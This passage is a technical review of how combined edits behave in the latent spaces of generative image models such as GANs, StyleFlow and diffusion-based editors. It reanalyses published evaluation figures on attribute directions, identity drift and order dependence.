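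Adversarial training isn't necessary for this arithmetic. In *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks*, Bojanowski, Joulin and colleagues (2017) trained a generator with DCGAN's design but no discriminator. The method, GLO, gives every training image its own code and adjusts the codes and the generator together until the generator reproduces the images. Bojanowski and colleagues then did the same sum with sunglasses, using the average of three codes for each term, and got an image resembling a woman in sunglasses.

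The shared architecture is one possible explanation. Another is GLO's starting point. Bojanowski and colleagues set the initial codes by principal component analysis of the images, so adding codes was at first equivalent to adding pixels. Training must have changed this relation, because the finished generator produces a partly turned face halfway between two codes, whereas mixing the pixels superimposes the two faces.

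### A direction for every word

Measuring how often combinations succeed requires many directions and judges who didn't choose them. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) had both in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, which used a BigGAN trained on photographs of 365 kinds of scene and focused on cottages, kitchens, lakes and medinas (outdoor markets).

They started with 64 random codes and found 20 directions for each, 1,280 in total. A random direction tends to change many things at once, so they adjusted most of the directions to disturb one chosen layer of the generator as little as possible, and they kept directions for different layers perpendicular. For each direction and each of the four scenes, a paid worker compared the images before and after a step of 6 along the direction and described the main changes in their own words. This gave 5,120 descriptions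 containing 2,800 different terms, of which 1,372 occurred more than once.

Most descriptions mentioned several changes, such as snow, a blue sky and dark clouds. To find a direction for each word, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that

direction for "tall red building" ≈ direction for "tall" + direction for "red" + direction for "building"

and used ridge regression, which minimises

‖WE − D‖² + 100‖E‖²

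Each row of W marks the words in one description, the matching row of D is the direction the worker described, and each row of E is the unknown direction for one word. The last term keeps the word directions short. If a word appears in n descriptions, always alone, its direction is the sum of the n described directions divided by n + 100, so a word used 20 times gets only a sixth of the average of its 20 directions. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that the additive assumption is a simplification, since "red" means different colours in "red hair" and "red brick".

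They then tested the directions on new workers. Each worker saw a starting image and four changed versions, and had to choose the one that matched a word such as "snow". The other three versions used directions for other words. Each word had 15 judgements, with five workers judging each of three new starting codes. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Test | Kitchen | Lake | Medina | Cottage | Average |
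|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, same kind of scene | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| One word, new kind of scene | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Two words together | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

In the same kind of scene, workers recognised 94 per cent of the words more often than chance would predict. Among the most common words, they recognised colours and other attributes 79 per cent of the time, objects 64 per cent, and words about shape or viewpoint 47 per cent. Rates varied widely between words. In lake scenes, every worker recognised "mountain", but only 13 per cent recognised "day".

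When directions learned on one kind of scene were tested on another, workers correctly identified the concept at a rate of 0.39. This is above chance but is not "a majority of the time", as Schwettmann and colleagues write. If workers either recognised the change or guessed among the four images, they recognised it only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent in the same kind of scene. Directions transferred best when workers had used the word for both kinds of scene. Some transfers were surprisingly successful, including one that put snow in a medina.

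### How often pairs should have worked

For the last row of the table, Schwettmann and colleagues averaged the directions for two words, such as "purple" and "people", and asked workers to find the image with both changes. They tested 50 randomly selected pairs. Workers had to recognise two things instead of one, which could explain some or all of the drop from 0.66 to 0.44. The following calculation estimates how large the drop would be if combining the directions did no damage.

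1. Correct the single-word score for guessing. If p is the chance of recognising a change, then p + (1 − p)/4 = 0.66, so p is about 0.55.
2. Assume that each part of a pair is still recognisable with probability 0.55, independently of the other.
3. Allow for the wrong answers. If the target combines a and b, the others combine a with c, b with d, and c with d. Two of the three share one part with the target.
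4. A worker who recognises both parts is right. One who recognises only a or only b has two candidates left and is right half the time. One who recognises neither is right a quarter of the time.

The expected score is therefore

p² + 2p(1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/4 = ((1 + p)/2)² ≈ 0.60

Some words are much easier to recognise than others, but this doesn't change the expected average when the pairs are random. The same calculation for each kind of scene gives:

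| Scene | Expected for pairs | Observed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Lake | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Medina | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Cottage | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

An observed score of 0.44 corresponds to recognising each part with a probability of about 0.33 instead of 0.55. So something made the individual changes harder to see, most of all on lakes. (In an example in the supplement, two of the wrong answers share the same part of the target. With that arrangement the expected score is 0.68, and the shortfall is even larger.)

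The score could have fallen to 0.44 even if the two effects added perfectly, so the drop doesn't show that the directions interfered with one another. Averaging two directions halves each of them, and a weaker change is harder to recognise. Schwettmann and colleagues used a step size of 6 in all their experiments. If the word directions had length 1, a single word moved the code 6 units, while a pair moved it only 3 units along each word's direction. They don't say whether they rescaled the averaged direction to length 1. If they did, and the two directions were perpendicular, the code moved 4.2 units along each, still less than 6.

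Testing single words at steps of 3 and 4.2 would settle this. Another option is to add the two directions without halving them, but this would move the code 8.5 units from its starting point instead of 6, which could cause other problems.

Workers who chose wrongly tended to choose an image with one of the two parts, which Schwettmann and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. But two of the three wrong answers had one of the parts, so guessing would often give the same result. They also found similar scores for pairs of words that had occurred in the same description and pairs that hadn't. That is evidence that the regression didn't need examples of each pair, but the generator may still have been trained on plenty of photographs with both features. Some pairs failed even though each word did better than chance on its own.

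### Combining parts of images instead of directions

A user can also specify a combination by pasting pieces of pictures together. In *Using Latent Space Regression to Analyze and Leverage Compositionality in GANs*, Chai, Wulff and Isola (2021) left the generator unchanged and trained a separate network to estimate an image's latent code, even when parts of the image were missing. They then made rough collages, such as the sky from one picture, the church from another and a tree from a third, estimated a code for each collage, and gave it to the generator.

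The network never saw a collage in training, yet its results looked far more realistic than the collages. For churches drawn by ProGAN, the collages had a Fréchet inception distance of 21.2 and the regenerated images 9.4, close to the 8.0 of the generator's ordinary images. For faces drawn by StyleGAN2, the distance fell from 92.2 to 24.1, still well above the 2.9 of ordinary generated faces. The generator also altered the pieces to make them fit, so the images became more realistic but less faithful to the collage.

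Chai and colleagues compared the collage method with blending the codes of two whole images. When they wanted white windows in a living room, blending also altered the fireplace and the couch, while the collage method changed the windows and kept more of the rest. Over 500 random examples, the collage method came closer to both source images in the relevant regions. For adding a smile, it did about as well as a direction learned from labels.

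They also used collages to do arithmetic like the glasses example with a single pair of images. They pasted a smiling mouth onto a face, subtracted the face's original code from its new one, and added the difference to the code of a second face. One pair was enough in their examples because the two images differed mainly in the mouth. DCGAN's arithmetic needed averaged codes because its faces also differed in many other ways.

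To measure how independently the parts of a face can vary, Chai and colleagues replaced one part, such as the nose, with the same part from 20 other faces. They regenerated the face each time, measured how much the pixels outside that part varied, and repeated this for 100 faces. Lower scores mean that the change was more confined to the replaced part.

| Replaced part | ProGAN | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
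| Background | 0.167 | 0.148 |
| Skin | 0.177 | 0.248 |
| Nose | 0.030 | 0.065 |
| Mouth | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| Hair | 0.170 | 0.140 |
| Average, including eyes and ears | 0.093 | 0.105 |

Noses and mouths vary quite independently of the rest of the face, while skin is the least independent. Chai and colleagues suggest that this is because skin depends heavily on the lighting, which affects the whole picture. On cars, changing the colour of one door changed the colour of the entire body, while changing a tyre affected little else. A generator that learned from real cars ought to link the colours of a door and a bonnet, so some of these linked changes are correct.

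The scores reflect both links inside the generator and errors by the network that estimates the codes. Chai and colleagues measured only one replacement at a time. But if two replacements changed nothing outside their own regions, their effects on the pixels would add exactly, so the low scores for noses and mouths suggest that these two would combine well.

### What happens to a face after several edits

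People editing a portrait usually want more than one change, and the small side effects of each can together make the face look like a different person. Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (*StyleFlow*, 2020) measured this by changing the pose, lighting and expression of StyleGAN2 faces one after another. They compared three methods that add a fixed direction with their own, which calculates a new path for each face.

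StyleFlow uses a normalising flow, a network that can run forwards or backwards. Forwards, it turns random numbers u and a list of attributes a into a code w. An edit runs it backwards and then forwards again:

1. Use classifiers to estimate the face's present attributes, a.
2. Run the flow backwards from w and a to find u, which should contain everything about the face that a doesn't describe.
3. Change one attribute to get a new list, a′.
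4. Run the flow forwards from u and a′ to get the edited code.
5. Apply the change only to the layers that suit the edit, such as the first few for pose.

Gradually changing the attribute moves w along a curve. The difference between the starting and ending w also depends on the face. Abdal and colleagues compared these differences for the same kind of edit on different faces and found angles of up to 36 degrees between them.

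The table shows the results after all three edits. Image2StyleGAN here means adding the difference between the codes of paired images. The similarity score comes from a face recogniser and has a maximum of 1.

| Method | Fréchet inception distance | Similarity to the original face | Recognised as the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image2StyleGAN | 82.5 | 0.870 | 0% |
| InterFaceGAN | 67.1 | 0.895 | 30% |
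| GANSpace | 64.7 | 0.902 | 55% |
| StyleFlow | 53.2 | 0.941 | 95% |

For a single change of expression, GANSpace scored slightly better than StyleFlow (0.973 against 0.967). StyleFlow does better mainly when several edits are applied to the same image.

Abdal and colleagues scored edits to real photographs both separately and in combination, so we can check whether the losses of similarity add up. With InterFaceGAN, similarity is 0.980 before any edit, because converting a photograph into a code already loses a little. Changing only the lighting lowers it by 0.028, and changing only the pose lowers it by 0.081. If the losses add, changing both should give 0.871, and the measured value is 0.874. The table gives the same comparison for the other methods, including StyleRig, which takes its controls from a three-dimensional face model.

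| Method | Lighting and pose: predicted | Measured | All three edits: predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | 0.871 | 0.874 | 0.854 | 0.765 |
| GANSpace | 0.883 | 0.893 | 0.872 | 0.884 |
| StyleRig | 0.921 | 0.941 | 0.901 | 0.925 |
| StyleFlow | 0.949 | 0.951 | 0.933 | 0.941 |

In most cases the loss is about as large as the sum of the separate losses, or slightly smaller. The drift over these few edits can therefore be explained by small amounts of damage from each edit adding up. InterFaceGAN with three edits is the exception, losing 0.089 more than predicted. Its directions may have pushed the codes out of the region where the generator produces good faces, which is how Abdal and colleagues explain the failures of fixed directions in general.

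Abdal and colleagues also measured whether a pose edit gives the same pose when it is combined with a different edit. In what they present as a test of order, they compared the pose after an expression edit followed by a pose edit with the pose after a pose edit followed by a lighting edit. The average difference, presumably in degrees, was 10.2 for InterFaceGAN, 10.5 for GANSpace, 4.7 for Image2StyleGAN and 1.6 for StyleFlow. Fixed directions give the same result in either order, though, so the differences of about 10 must come from the expression or lighting direction, which either turns the head itself or changes how far the pose direction turns it.

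StyleFlow still gave better results than the competing methods when Abdal and colleagues replaced its curved paths with straight lines between the same end points, so the curves alone don't explain its success. StyleFlow also adapts each edit to the face, restricts it to suitable layers and learns all the attributes together. Learning them one at a time gave worse results, with a pose edit changing the person's identity and a gender edit changing the age.

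### When the order of edits matters

Unlike fixed directions, curved paths can give different results depending on the order of the edits. Suppose edit A moves a code one unit to the right, and edit B moves it up by an amount equal to its horizontal position. Starting from (1, 0), A followed by B leads to (2, 0) and then (2, 2). B followed by A leads to (1, 1) and then (2, 1). A user who adds a smile and then turns the head could get a different picture from one who does the reverse.

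Aoshima and Matsubara (2022), in *Deep Curvilinear Editing*, designed a method that allows curved paths without this problem. It uses an invertible network m to map the latent space to a second space, adds ordinary straight directions there, and maps the result back:

new code = m⁻¹(m(z) + a + b)

The order can't matter because addition in the second space doesn't depend on it. On StyleGAN2 faces, they compared the method with Voynov and Babenko's straight directions and with the curved paths of WarpedGANSpace. For the three pairs of attributes tested, reversing the order changed the attribute scores by up to 11.4 per cent with WarpedGANSpace, and by less than 0.7 per cent with the other two methods.

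Edits can give the same result in any order and still have large side effects. With the straight directions, changing a face's fringe by 0.1 on the classifier's scale also changed its age score by 0.175 and its gender score by 0.172, both more than the intended change. The new method reduced these side effects to 0.040 and 0.038, but its age direction changed the fringe score by 0.137.

It also preserved identity best, losing an average of 16 per cent across six attributes, against 25 per cent for the straight directions and 24 per cent for WarpedGANSpace. (The published averages are higher, at 19.2, 29.9 and 29.3, apparently because the six-attribute totals were divided by five.) For all three methods, longer steps lost more identity. The method needs attributes that change continuously, so Aoshima and Matsubara exclude sunglasses, the feature used in the best-known example of latent arithmetic.

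### Combined edits in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still combine edits by adding directions. *Efficient Few-shot Identity Preserving Attribute Editing for 3D-aware Deep Generative Models* (2025) adds them one after another in a GAN that can show a face from several angles, and presents the faces at each stage. Its directions appear to preserve the person's identity, while GANSpace's directions for ageing and glasses change it.

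Much of the recent work uses diffusion models. *SAEdit* (2025) contains a grid of images in which smiling increases from left to right and glasses appear from top to bottom, while the rest of the picture apparently stays the same. In another example, the edits make a woman laugh and the man beside her look old. These pictures were selected and, like the ss-InfoGAN grids, have no attribute scores.

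*All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) applies smiling, make-up, a hat and old age to the same person. It also evaluates single-attribute and multi-attribute edits, describes multi-attribute editing as harder, and reports that its method beats two earlier ones at that task. Ranking the methods can't show whether the four changes have the same effects together as they do separately.

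*Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) measures drift in current image editors over several rounds of edits. For most of them, similarity to the original person falls as the edits accumulate. Each round starts from the previous output, so an error becomes part of the next input. The system that performed best, PHOTA, keeps the person's identity available in every round instead of relying on the latest image. Fixed latent directions avoid this buildup of errors, because a user can add all of them to the original code and generate one image. Drift in StyleGAN2 must therefore come from the directions and the generator.

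### Why combinations fail

**Entangled directions** cause the most predictable failures. Suppose a glasses direction makes a face look 2 years older, and a grey-hair direction makes it look 5 years older, not counting the effect of the hair itself. Together they may add exactly 7 years, so the interaction is zero, but the user wanted only glasses and grey hair. Measuring each direction alone is enough to detect this problem. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) attributes this kind of side effect to directions that aren't perpendicular, and replaces the directions with a separate editing network. InterFaceGAN's projection can remove the overlap in some latent spaces.

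**Large steps** that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined, because together they move the code farther. Two perpendicular steps of 4 units move a code 5.7 units from its starting point, and four such steps move it 8 units. In ProGAN, faces began to lose their identity about 5 units from an attribute's boundary. If step size is the cause, shortening both steps should help a great deal, since interactions shrink faster than the separate effects.

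**Local meaning**, where a direction's effect depends on the starting image, is a problem even for small steps. GANSpace's wrinkles edit would stop working if another edit turned the adult into a child. The 36-degree differences between StyleFlow's edits are consistent with this, as is the poor transfer of word directions from kitchens to lakes. *StyleComposer* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that isn't a GAN. Edit directions clustered by starting scene, and gradual hue changes followed curves that differed between scenes. One test is to apply the smile direction alone to faces that already have glasses. If that edit also fails, the length of the combined step isn't the cause.

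**Combinations that are rare in the data** give the generator little to learn from. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) examines an attempt to add bangs to a man in StyleGAN2. The edit also altered layers linked to gender, face structure and make-up, and the paper's explanation is that most of the examples with bangs were women. Rare combinations can still work, as the snowy medina and the unseen words from speech networks show.

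Changing the training data can help. Chai and colleagues found that men smiled less often than women in both CelebA-HQ and the faces generated from it. They swapped mouths between training photographs to even out the rates, then trained a new GAN on the result. The gap shrank in the new GAN's faces, although the change affected men more than women.

These causes can overlap. The bangs direction is entangled with gender probably because men with bangs are rare, so correcting the direction may not be enough. The correction would help only if the generator can produce such men, which researchers could check by generating many random faces and counting the men with bangs.
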